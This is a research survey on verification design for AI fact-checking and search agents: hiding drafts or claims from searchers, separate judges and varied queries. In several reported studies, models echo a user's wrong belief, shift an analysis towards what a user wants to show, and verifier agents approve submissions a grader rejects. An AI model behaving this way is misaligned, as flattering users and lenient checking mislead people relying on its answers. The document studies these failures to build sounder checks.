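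Hiding only who made the claim may help little. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated a user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the answer the user proposed, and found that for short factual questions the proposed answer had almost all the effect. This suggests that a searcher that still sees a proposed answer, such as "30%", is barely blinded even if it doesn't know who proposed it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same answer to the user, a friend, a professor or a lookup tool. Researchers could use this design to test the effect on search by comparing the queries an agent writes in each case.

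### Chain-of-Verification

The idea of hiding a draft from a language model that checks it goes back at least to Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They observed that a model that can see its own mistakes tends to repeat them. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would test the facts in it.
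3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in the light of the answers.

In one example, the model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The plan contains the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model answers "Chicago" and removes her from the list.

The versions of the method differ in what the model can see during the third step. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the questions in one pass with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it plans the questions in one prompt and answers them in another that omits the draft. In the factored version, it also answers each question in a separate prompt, so the answers can't influence each other. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a version in which the model compares each answer with the draft before revising.

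The table gives the scores for Llama 65B, an early open model. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct, F1 combines precision with completeness, and FActScore is the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic checker finds supported.

| Version | Wikidata lists (precision) | Wikipedia category lists (precision) | Short factual questions (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
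| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, but on three of them the larger gain came from asking the questions in the first place. On the Wikidata lists, for instance, the joint version, which leaves the draft visible, scored 0.12 higher than the draft, and the two-step version, which hides it, added another 0.07. Answering each question separately made little further difference on the lists. On biographies, the largest gain came from the comparison step, where the model sees the draft again.

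A smaller test compared yes/no questions that gave away the draft's answer, like "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", with open questions, like "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the factored version, precision on the category lists was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version, it was 0.15 with both. Leaving the answer out of the question therefore helped only when the draft was also hidden. The test covered just 55 list questions, so the difference is suggestive at best.

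The method also removed correct answers. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. For the category lists, the published counts for the two-step version imply a precision of about 0.49, but the reported precision is 0.21, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

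In Chain-of-Verification, the model answered its verification questions from memory, without a search tool. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding retrieval as an extension. Their results therefore show that a visible draft can distort what a model recalls, but they don't show whether it also distorts a search.

Later systems apply the same principle to documents. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn a draft into question-and-answer pairs, then have a checker answer the questions from the supplied documents without seeing the draft. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) hides a medical system's working hypotheses from the component that decides which evidence to admit. In both systems, the blinded component mainly judges evidence rather than searching for it.

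#### A retest on chemistry and materials

Newer models gained much less from the procedure in a study of scientific facts. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) ran Chain-of-Verification without tools on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models had to give molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups (which describe the symmetry of a crystal). The error rates below count only the cases in which a model gave a definite answer that the grading program could read.

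| Type of fact | Without checking | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The figure for formation energy corrects for a grading error. The grading program misread the typographic minus sign in about a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers, which had made the method look worse than it was.

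For comparison, a program that checked the models' formulas against a chemical database, and gave them the right value when it found a mistake, cut the error rate from 22% to 4%. The contrast is probably because the models had never learned many of these facts. They made no formula errors on the best-known compounds but got 58% wrong on the most recent ones. In the 2023 experiment, only about 17% of the names in the model's Wikidata lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly, so these answers were often right where its draft was wrong.

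Hiding a draft can keep a model from copying it but can't supply facts the model never learned. A searcher can find those facts, so the retest doesn't rule out a benefit from hiding the draft from a searcher. The retest also compared the whole procedure with no procedure, and didn't test a version that left the draft visible.

### Experiments with search agents

The cleanest relevant comparison comes from Xiao and Yu, whose control agents never saw the user's belief.

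Blinding protected the models that a wrong belief had harmed, but it also took away the benefit of a correct one. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 43.5 points of accuracy when the user was wrong and gained 30.5 when the user was right. If w is the share of beliefs that are wrong, hiding them changes Luna's accuracy by

43.5w − 30.5(1 − w)

Hiding all the beliefs would raise accuracy only if more than about 41% of them were wrong. If one in five were wrong, hiding them all would lower accuracy by 15.7 points.

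That calculation counts mere agreement with a correct user as success, which puts blinding at a disadvantage. An agent that agreed with every user would score 80% when 80% of users were right, but it would never catch a user's error. Luna's gain from correct beliefs may come partly from such agreement.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested draft answers instead of users' beliefs. They asked four open models difficult questions without any documents and recorded the wrong answers. They then gave each model passages that contained the right answer, and compared its accuracy on the same passages with and without its own wrong answer in the conversation. A confident draft ("The answer is...") lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16.1 points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points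 and gpt-oss lost 12.6.

Those losses occurred without any searching, so hiding the draft from the searcher could not have prevented them. The draft would also have to be hidden from the component that reads the passages.

Models repeated the draft more often when the evidence was poor. When the passages were on the right topic but contained neither the right answer nor the draft's, 81.8% of definite answers given after a confident draft repeated it. When the passages came from relevant documents but still lacked the answer, the figure was 53.2%. Hedging the draft ("My best guess is...") reduced these figures to 58.6% and 29.5%. Some models might have given the same wrong answer again without seeing the draft, so the draft may not have caused all of this repetition.

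Pagadala and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents. When the agents could see a wrong answer, listing 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of documents containing the answer that they found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. In a test on about 25 questions, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, and the agents often didn't open it. When the researchers put the decisive passage into the prompt, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an uninformative passage.

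This is discouraging for designs that blind only the searcher, because they mainly change which documents the searcher finds. For these two agents, finding more of the right documents was not enough. Bakke and Heggelund's finding that balanced search texts barely changed the score supports the same conclusion.

#### Leading premises

A question's wording can also imply a belief. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) turns each claim into five requests, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. For City A, a mild version might be "I think the charge cut traffic by 30%, is that right?" and a stronger one "What evidence shows that the charge cut traffic by 30%?" *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) uses three versions of health questions: one neutral, one with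 a premise that agrees with the medical evidence, and one with a premise that contradicts it, such as "My doctor told me that..."

These designs change the user's request as a whole. To test whether the premise distorts the search, a researcher would have to give the leading version to the searcher and the same neutral version to every judge.

Another approach is to leave the premise in and check it. But *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of a question's premises made a system worse at answering questions in general. A rewriter that wrongly "corrected" the date of City A's charge would send the searcher to the wrong year.

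There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that hides the claim from the searcher alone while keeping the judge, the number of searches and the amount of text the same. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, one agent both searched and judged, so hiding the belief blinded both the search and the judgment. Their question was also neutral from the start, so they tested removing an added belief rather than rewriting a claim.

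### Why a searcher may need the claim

A query that contains the draft answer can find the document that refutes it. For example, CounterRefine's search for a supposed prizewinner turned up the list of actual winners. Queries that contain a claim can also find many published corrections of it. A fact-check of City A's charge would probably quote the 30% figure in its headline, so searching for "30%" is a good way to find it, while a neutral question about traffic levels could easily miss it.

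Some claims can't be rewritten as neutral questions without losing details the searcher needs. If the claim is that the mayor said "traffic is down 30%", the searcher needs the mayor's name and preferably the exact words. Searching for "What has the mayor said about traffic?" could return hundreds of speeches. Claims about a particular photograph, court ruling or scientific paper have the same problem.

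The developers' report *Apodex 1.1* (2026) argues for hiding less. It agrees that a verifier that inherits the full working history of the agent it checks will be "easily anchored by the same assumptions". But a verifier that has to solve the whole problem again can make new mistakes, so the system gives the verifier one specific claim, with the supporting evidence and any constraint the answer must meet. For City A, such a verifier would see the 30% figure but not the searches and reasoning that led another agent to accept it. This is a reasonable compromise for long research tasks, but it offers less protection when the bias comes from the wording of the claim itself.

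### How the claim leaks back

Blinding fails if the searcher can work out what the rewriter removed. "How much did traffic fall after City A introduced its congestion charge?" leaves out the 30% but reveals the claimed direction. Even "How did traffic change after the congestion charge?" hints at the direction, because most people who mention such a charge claim that it reduced traffic.

Claims about well-known topics are harder to hide from the searcher. A language model given the question "What is the relationship between 5G and COVID-19?" will almost certainly recognise the rumour behind it, because the rumour appeared in its training data.

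Search results can also reveal the claim to a searcher that started out blind to it. In Xiao and Yu's control condition, between 14% and 16% of the queries from Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 contained the name of the wrong author, although neither the user nor the question had mentioned it. The names were fictional, so the agents must have picked them up from documents they had already found.

One way to measure leakage is to ask another model to guess the claim from the queries:

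1. Write two versions of each claim that differ only in the detail to be hidden, such as "cut traffic by 30%" and "raised traffic by 30%".
2. Choose one version at random and give it to the rewriter.
3. Show the guesser the searcher's queries and both versions, and ask which version the rewriter received.

If a guesser can tell the direction from the queries in a share L of cases and guesses blindly in the rest, getting half of those right, its accuracy is a = L + (1 − L)/2, so L = 2a − 1. For example, if it guesses correctly on 130 of 200 claims, a is 0.65 and L is 0.30, so the queries reveal the direction in about 30% of cases.

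This test can miss leakage from famous topics. A guesser that always picks the familiar rumour will be right only half the time, because the rewriter received the reverse of the rumour in the other half of cases. Researchers should therefore also show the guesser the queries without any options, ask what claim someone is probably checking, and count how often it names the rumour. Testing the first query separately from the later ones would also be useful, since the later ones may reflect what the searcher has read.

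Xiao and Yu used a simpler measure, the share of queries that contain the believed answer. When the user named the wrong author, this share rose from 15% to 68% for Sol and from 0% to 15% for Qwen3-Next, but fell from 12% to 8% for MiniMax M2.5. All three models lost at least 21 points of accuracy. Counting names can therefore detect obvious leakage into the queries, but a low count doesn't show that the belief had no effect on the agent.

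### Sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners can work blind at first and informed later. In sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, the examiner interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile and comparing the two. The written record makes it harder to reinterpret an ambiguous sample to fit the suspect, and easier for others to notice if someone does.

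A 2006 experiment by Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron shows why such a procedure might be needed. They gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each examiner had declared a match years earlier. This time, they told the examiners that the prints came from a case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original judgment. Five people are too few to estimate how often context changes an expert's mind. The experiment also tested how people interpret evidence they are given, whereas a searcher decides what evidence to collect.

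A verifier could follow the same order. For City A, the searcher would start with the neutral question about total traffic before and after the charge, and record that the roadside counters show a 12% fall. The system would then reveal the full claim, and the searcher could use the 30% figure to find the press release in a second round of searches. The log would show which evidence the searcher found before it saw the claim, and the judge would have to explain any change between the two rounds.

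In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), people who checked an AI system's answers first recorded how likely they thought each of two options was. They then revealed the AI's answer, recorded their probabilities again, and researched the question online for at least 20 minutes. The first record lets the researchers measure how far the AI's answer moved people. But people already knew that answer when they wrote their first search query. To blind the search as well, the researchers would have needed people to do some of the online research before they saw the answer.

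## Does it help to have one agent search and another judge?

An agent that both searches and judges reads the evidence with its search history in its context. That history includes the line of enquiry it chose, the pages it passed over and perhaps a provisional answer, any of which can affect how it reads the next document. Xiao and Yu found that a history of ten fruitless steps stopped some agents from changing direction.

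Some designers therefore leave the verdict to a separate judge, which starts with no history and so has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. The searcher and the judge can run on the same model, because a new call includes only what the designer passes to it. A verifier can also combine a fresh judge with a searcher that doesn't see the claim.

### What the searcher hands over

The judge's independence depends on what it receives.

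| Handed to the judge | What the judge gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | Context, such as which vehicles a traffic figure covers | Few documents fit, and the judge may overlook the decisive line |
| Extracts | More sources in the same space | The searcher may cut the sentence that limits the 30% to private cars |
| A summary | Less to read | The searcher's interpretation replaces the evidence |
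| The queries | A way to see whether the search was one-sided | Loaded wording may reveal what the searcher believed |
| Searches that failed | A record of what the searcher looked for and didn't find | The judge may take a weak search as proof that nothing exists |
| The searcher's verdict or confidence | A second opinion | The judge may simply agree |

Existing systems differ widely in what they give the judge. In the four-agent system from *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, the judge receives extracts, each with its web address and a rating of the publisher's credibility. *Tool-MAD* (2026), in which two agents search and debate, gives its judge the claim, the whole debate, the retrieved evidence and a score for the consistency and relevance of each agent's arguments. That judge has plenty of context, but it also reads everything the searchers wrote in defence of their answers.

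*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one described earlier, describes a design that hides more from the judge. Two agents propose quotations that support or refute the claim. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing who proposed it or whether it was proposed as support or refutation. The paper cites earlier research in which a model's rating moved towards a score in its prompt, even when the model was told to disregard that score. Withholding the searcher's opinion therefore seems safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

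The searcher's confidence may not be worth passing to the judge either. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that checked claims against supplied evidence. The agents were right about 58% of the time when they reported confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 62.9% when they reported confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

These results favour having the searcher give the judge extracts with their surrounding paragraphs, access to the full documents, and a list of every query, including those that found nothing. The searcher would not pass on its summary or opinion. None of these studies compares different kinds of handover, so this is an inference from indirect evidence.

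### A fair judge with one-sided documents

A neutral judge can't correct for documents it never receives. Suppose the searcher searches for City A's congestion charge using the claim's wording and brings back ten articles based on the press release. Even a neutral judge would find ten sources for the 30% figure and none against it.

Showing the judge the search queries would help a little. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false, and the judge treats a favourable article as three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true. One such article raises the probability to 75%. But a search for the press release's own phrases might find a favourable article with probability 0.99 if the claim were true and 0.95 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.04, and the probability rises to 51%. A judge given the queries can make this correction, but it still has no evidence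 that traffic fell by 12%, so it can only answer "undecided" or request another search.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a judge that scores, from 0 to 1, whether the collected papers are enough to decide the claim. The rationale is that stopping early can leave a verdict based on one-sided evidence, while searching longer can add noise. However, the judge may score ten papers that all agree as sufficient even if the search missed opposing evidence.

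Judges are better at withholding a verdict when the documents are plainly irrelevant. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages collected for other claims, their systems gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. But in the group's other study, the verifier gave definite verdicts on most of the undecidable claims when it could search all of Wikipedia for passages on the subject.

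### Fact-checkers with separate roles

The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* divides the work among four agents. The first splits a claim into simple statements, and the second writes queries for each. The third searches the web, drops publishers with poor ratings, and extracts passages from each query's highest-ranked remaining source. The fourth labels each statement "supported" or "not supported". It has no "undecided" option, so a search that finds too little can lead to a false refutation.

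With GPT-4o-mini and three queries per statement, the four-agent system had the highest F1 score in five of seven tests. (The paper claims six, but in its results a rival scored higher in one of those.) There is little reason to credit the separate judge, because no version merged the judge with the searcher. The number of queries made a large difference on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims, where the system scored 0.770 with three queries per statement and 0.462 with one. The best rival, FOLK, scored 0.737. The system also read full articles and screened publishers, whereas FOLK relied on search snippets.

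*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the roles further, but its system never searches. A Skeptic questions a draft answer, a Responder defends it, and a Researcher checks the disputed facts. A Judge then accepts the draft, sends it back or orders a new plan. The Researcher relies on what the model learned in training, so it shares any gaps in the other agents' knowledge.

MAVEN raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on TruthfulQA from 85.7% to 90.0%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.0%, or two questions in 300, using an average of about 45,000 tokens per question. Without the repeated rounds of criticism, MAVEN scored 76.7% on StrategyQA, lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. The repeated criticism therefore matters within MAVEN, but Yao and colleagues removed steps instead of giving them all to one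 agent, so their tests can't show whether separating the roles helps.

Finding evidence also mattered far more than having another agent plan or reason about the evidence in AgentFact, a system for checking claims that combine text and images. According to *RW-Post* (2025), AgentFact's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.3% without the agent that searches for text. It fell only to 52.7% without the planning agent and to 54.1% without the agent that reasons about the evidence along the way.

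#### One searcher for each side

A designer could also have one agent search for evidence supporting the claim and another for evidence against it, then have a judge read what both found. There seems to be no clean test of this design with retrieval. One of Tool-MAD's two searchers uses a fixed collection and the other uses the live web, but neither is assigned a side. The judge steps in only if the searchers fail to agree, so the judge can't correct an error they share.

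Pavlíček and colleagues' multi-role system, the Tribunal, comes closer. An Advocate quotes evidence for or against the claim. A Challenger, which can't see the Advocate's reply, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks that the quotations are genuine, the auditor judges them, and fixed rules turn the accepted quotations into a verdict.

In an earlier comparison, where the system could retrieve archived web pages, the Tribunal got three fewer claims right than a single judge on each of two sets of 100. It also used 12 to 13 times as many model calls. It did worse because it abstained or failed to finish on some claims, and it never overturned a correct verdict. But in the full system a separate role requests further searches, so this comparison didn't test rival searchers either. Biswas and Uzuner's searches with a claim and its negation remain the nearest evidence,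 and they produced modest gains.

### Where search agents lose the answer

A fresh judge can recover the right answer only if the search has already found the evidence. The full results of the 25-question test by Pagadala and colleagues show where Nemotron and Qwen3.5 failed, both when they searched unaided and when the researchers helped them. Each pair of percentages below gives the result without the agent's earlier wrong answer in the conversation, then with it.

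| Measure | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: page with the answer appeared in the results | 42%, 31% | 44%, 44% |
| Unaided: agent opened a decisive source | 19%, 8% | 24%, 32% |
| Page placed first: agent opened a decisive source | 38%, 46% | 40%, 36% |
| Accuracy gained by placing the page first (points) | +10.0 | +22.0 |
| Accuracy gained by supplying the passage (points) | +26.0 | +57.1 |

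Most of the losses came before the agents had read anything decisive. In more than half of the unaided runs, the right page never appeared. Even when it was at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive source less than half the time. Nemotron's gain from having the page placed first is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Nemotron also often failed to finish. In 19 of the 51 runs in which the decisive passage was in its prompt from the start, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. It was right in 21 of the 51 (41%). When it received the same passages and questions in a test without searching, it was right 93 times out of 104 (89%). Qwen3.5 did about equally well in both settings, with 44 of 50 right (88%) when it could search and 89 of 100 (89%) when it couldn't.

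The results from Pagadala and colleagues are some of the better evidence for a separate judge, although the study wasn't designed to test one. A fresh call containing only the question and the passage would probably have recovered many of Nemotron's missing answers, but it would have done little for Qwen3.5. The gap for Nemotron is slightly exaggerated because the scoring program rejected four correct answers that were in bold type. Failing to stop is also a different fault from defending an earlier answer.

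A larger set of runs on 100 questions shows how much it matters what the searching agent passes to the judge. Qwen3.5 repeated its earlier wrong answer in ten cases. Its searches had returned the right page in eight of them, but it had opened that page in only three. A judge that received every page in the results might have corrected several of these errors, while one that received only the opened pages would have had less evidence. Nemotron repeated its wrong answer 21 times and never found the right page, so no judge could have helped by reading its results more carefully.

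### Is it the separation or the extra calls?

Adding a second role usually means more model calls, which can improve accuracy on their own. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) compares separate roles with merged ones in a system that decides cases where information may be missing. One agent extracts facts, another verifies them and a third supervises. The full system was right on 89% of the cases that lacked enough information to decide. Merging two of the roles lowered this to 70% or 73%, depending on which two, and a single agent that did everything in one pass scored 75%.

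Separation seems to have helped, but the merged versions also made fewer passes over the material. The single agent did slightly better than either two-agent version, which suggests that additional separation isn't always useful in itself.

Pavlíček and colleagues controlled for cost, but only at the judging stage. The systems they compared could not search. Each system received the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims.

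| System | Correct verdicts (of 300) |
|---|---|
| One judge, 9-billion-parameter model | 186 |
| One judge, 27-billion-parameter model of the same family | 156 |
| Majority of five verdicts from the smaller judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone, with various models in its roles | 153–164 |
| Smaller judge, replaced wherever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

Asking the same judge five times worked as well as adding the Tribunal and cost about the same. On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the smaller judge because it abstained on almost half of the claims. As a second opinion, it overturned four or five of every 100 correct verdicts. That is about eight of the smaller judge's correct verdicts, so the Tribunal must have corrected about 17 wrong ones for a net gain of nine. These gains are only about three points, and the group's other study treated differences of up to four points as too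 small to count.

Ji's panel of a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert makes six model calls per claim. On six benchmarks, its accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below. The single judge was a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, so the gains may not come from using a panel. In a further test, 49 of 120 items stayed wrong however Ji rewrote the roles. All three agents used the same model and read the same evidence, and they tended to make the same mistakes.

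Research on other tasks is no more encouraging. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no significant difference between one agent and a team of planner, executor and critic. *PACE* (2026) pooled, from eight studies, 474 comparisons in which the single agent could draw repeated samples or had a matched budget. The multi-agent systems scored 0.042 lower on average than the single agents.

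A separate checker can also be too lenient. In *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents with strictly separate roles, the verifying agents approved 49.4% of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected.

None of these studies isolates the effect of having separate agents search and judge. To do that, researchers would need to keep the queries, documents and number of calls the same, and compare verdicts from the agent that searched with verdicts from a fresh one.

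### What still sways a separate judge

#### The expected verdict

A judge with no search history can still respond to what the user seems to want. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models simulated data on hospital prices before and after a merger. The data contained a true average rise of 4.17% by the end of the period. A neutral prompt asked for the effect of the merger. Two others began "I want to show", and one went on to say that hospitals raised prices, the other that they did not. Most models answered each prompt 30 times.

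The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often shifted the most under pressure to find no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all lowered their estimates sharply. The task gave them many ways to analyse the data, so a judge that only reads documents may have less room to shift, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, a stronger model still needs neutral wording. The judge should be given the claim and asked whether the documents support it, refute it or leave it undecided, with no hint of the expected verdict.

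A model under pressure from a user may decline to answer instead of agreeing. In Pagadala and colleagues' tests with supplied passages, gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly when it saw no earlier answer. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, it failed to answer 67 of these correctly. It declined to answer in 34 of those cases and adopted the user's answer in only 19. A designer who counted only agreement with the user would miss most of the 67 failures.

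#### Repetition

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used yes/no questions on disputed subjects to test how repeated evidence affects models. Each model first answered without documents. It then received up to ten documents that opposed its answer, either separate sources or rewordings of a single source. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Model | Separate sources | One source, reworded |
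|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Separate sources influenced Llama more than repetition did when there were only one or two documents, but repetition had more influence as the number grew. Document quality may partly explain the difference, since about three-quarters of the documents in the collection were rated weak and a set of separate sources could easily include some barely relevant ones. The questions were also contested, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake.

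To fix this, the system should group articles by where their figure came from before the judge reads anything, keep one from each group, and tell the judge that the others share its source. Removing only articles with identical text would not be enough for City A, because news sites may have reworded the press release.

Including documents from both sides also helps. When Naphade first gave the models one document for each answer, they changed their answers less often and repetition had less effect. Llama then gave more weight to separate sources, although some smaller models still responded more to rewordings.

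#### Order

Naphade also found that models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document supporting it came first, with a difference of 3.5% for Llama. In Ji's panel, the order in which the agents spoke changed accuracy on scientific claims from 73.2% to 81.2%, but by no more than four points on the other five benchmarks. Xiao and Yu detected no effect of order in nine of ten models that received all the evidence in full, so the problem may be small for newer models with short documents.

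Shuffling the documents takes no extra compute, but a single shuffle only makes the error from their order random. It is better to run the judge several times with the documents in different orders and take the majority verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues' vote of five worked this way, so part of its small gain may come from evening out order effects.

A judge's own explanation doesn't reliably show whether any of this has affected it. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions. Removing the press release and running the judge again would be a better way to learn whether a verdict on City A depends on it.

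## Does using several models to write the queries find more of the evidence?

A separate judge can't assess a document that the search never found, and one model's queries may all miss it for the same reason. Suppose one model keeps searching for "congestion charge effect", while another searches for "annual traffic counts". The second search may find City A's roadside counts when the first doesn't. Using several models to write the queries is meant to find documents that a single model would miss. How much it helps depends on how often the models miss the same document.

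### When two queries miss together

Suppose that each of two queries misses the decisive document with probability m, and that the correlation between their misses is r. The probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If the misses are independent, r is 0 and the total is m². If the queries always miss together, r is 1, the total is m, and the second query doesn't help.

If each query misses the document 40% of the time (m = 0.4), adding a second query raises the chance of finding it from 60% to 84% when the misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only to about 70% when r = 0.6. The correlation can also be negative, for example when one query targets official statistics and the other targets news reports, because each is likely to find what the other misses. At r = −0.3, the second query raises the chance to about 91%.

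Using different models does not guarantee a low r, because the models usually share a search engine and its index. Suppose a quarter of decisive documents are missing from the index, and two models' queries each independently miss 20% of the rest. Each query then misses 40% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), and both miss 28% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04). r is then 0.5, entirely because of the shared index. A document that the engine ranks below dozens of copies of a press release is almost as hard to find as one missing from the index.

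Models given the same claim also start from the same words. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The terms in the assistants' queries came mostly from the conversation and, in later searches, from earlier results. Only a small share came from the model's own knowledge. Two models that receive the same claim about City A may therefore write much the same query.

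Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formal account of this limit for AI critics that check statements. Let α be the share of statements that are false, and c the share of those that fall in a blind spot common to all the critics. Each of n critics independently catches a false statement outside the blind spot with probability s. If the system fixes every error that a critic catches, the share of statements that remain false is

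α[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ⁿ]

Adding critics shrinks the second term towards zero, but the total can't fall below αc. The part in brackets also describes the incomplete index, with c = 0.25 and s = 0.8. One query misses 40% of decisive documents, two miss 28%, and three miss 25.6%, but further queries can't bring the miss rate below 25%. Gutiérrez concludes that only something new, such as other evidence sources, tools or human expertise, can reduce the blind spot. The model doesn't determine c, so a designer would have to measure it for each system.

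### Four sources of variety

Using several models is only one way to vary a search.

| What varies | Example for City A | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Models from two companies each write a query | The claim's wording and the search engine |
| The prompt or viewpoint | One model searches first as a traffic engineer, then as a critic of the charge | The model's knowledge and the search engine |
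| The sample | One model responds to the same prompt three times | The prompt, the model's habits and the search engine |
| The engine or collection | One query goes to a web search engine and to the city's data archive | The query |

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare all four with the same number of queries and measure both the new documents found and the accuracy of the verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from research on query expansion, in which a model adds text to a query to help it match relevant documents.

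#### Different prompts

In *EviQE*, Le, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) had one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite each query using ten methods, such as writing an imaginary passage that answers it. They sent the original and rewritten queries to the same keyword search tool and pooled the top ten passages from each.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the pool contained 92.1% of the relevant documents, compared with 86.3% for the best single method. The gains on seven other collections ranged from 4 to 15 percentage points. But the SciFact pool held about 23 passages per claim, while a single method returned ten, so some of the gain could come from looking at more results.

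The queries also tended to miss the same documents. On SciFact, the best method missed 13.7% of the relevant documents. Two equally good methods with independent misses would together have missed less than 2%, but all eleven queries together missed 7.9%.

Another test had the system read more results from a single query. A larger model graded passages for relevance and chose the best ten, which Qwen then used to write a final query. Le and colleagues scored the resulting ranking with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.

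| Where the ten passages came from | SciFact | Average of five collections, including SciFact | Average of three web-search collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 results for the original query | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.540 |
| Pool from all eleven queries | 0.744 | 0.551 | 0.576 |

Using several models to write the queries helped on average. But on SciFact, the only collection tested that was built for checking claims, reading further down a single list of search results worked just as well.

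The benefit may also shrink as models improve. With Qwen writing the text, the full system scored 0.576 on the web-search collections, compared with 0.553 for the best single rewriting method. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the scores were 0.575 and 0.574. This comparison favors the single method, because the researchers picked the best method for each collection after seeing the results.

#### Different models

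In *MERGE* (Ho, Shih and colleagues, 2026), three small models from different companies each expand the query, and a larger model merges their text into one query for a single search. The scores below are nDCG@10 as percentages. Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Text sent to the search tool | SciFact | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 67.6 | 30.5 |
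| Expansion by Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 34.6 |
| Expansion by Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 41.1 |
| Expansion by Mistral 7B | 70.5 | 38.8 |
| All three, merged by Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 45.4 |

The merged query beat the best single model by 0.9 points on SciFact and 4.4 on Natural Questions. Some of that gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. The expansions often contain a guess at the answer, such as the name of a Cuban revolutionary leader, and a larger model may guess better. Ho and colleagues did not test the larger model alone, and they did not have it merge three samples from one small model.

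Better prompts helped more than additional models on SciFact. Automatically tuning every prompt on examples with known relevant documents raised the merged query's score by 3.6 points. Without tuning, the merged query did worse than the original query on two collections. On one of them, Touché-2020, which contains arguments on debatable questions, the score fell from 44.2 to 38.7. Tuned prompts raised it to at least 50.2.

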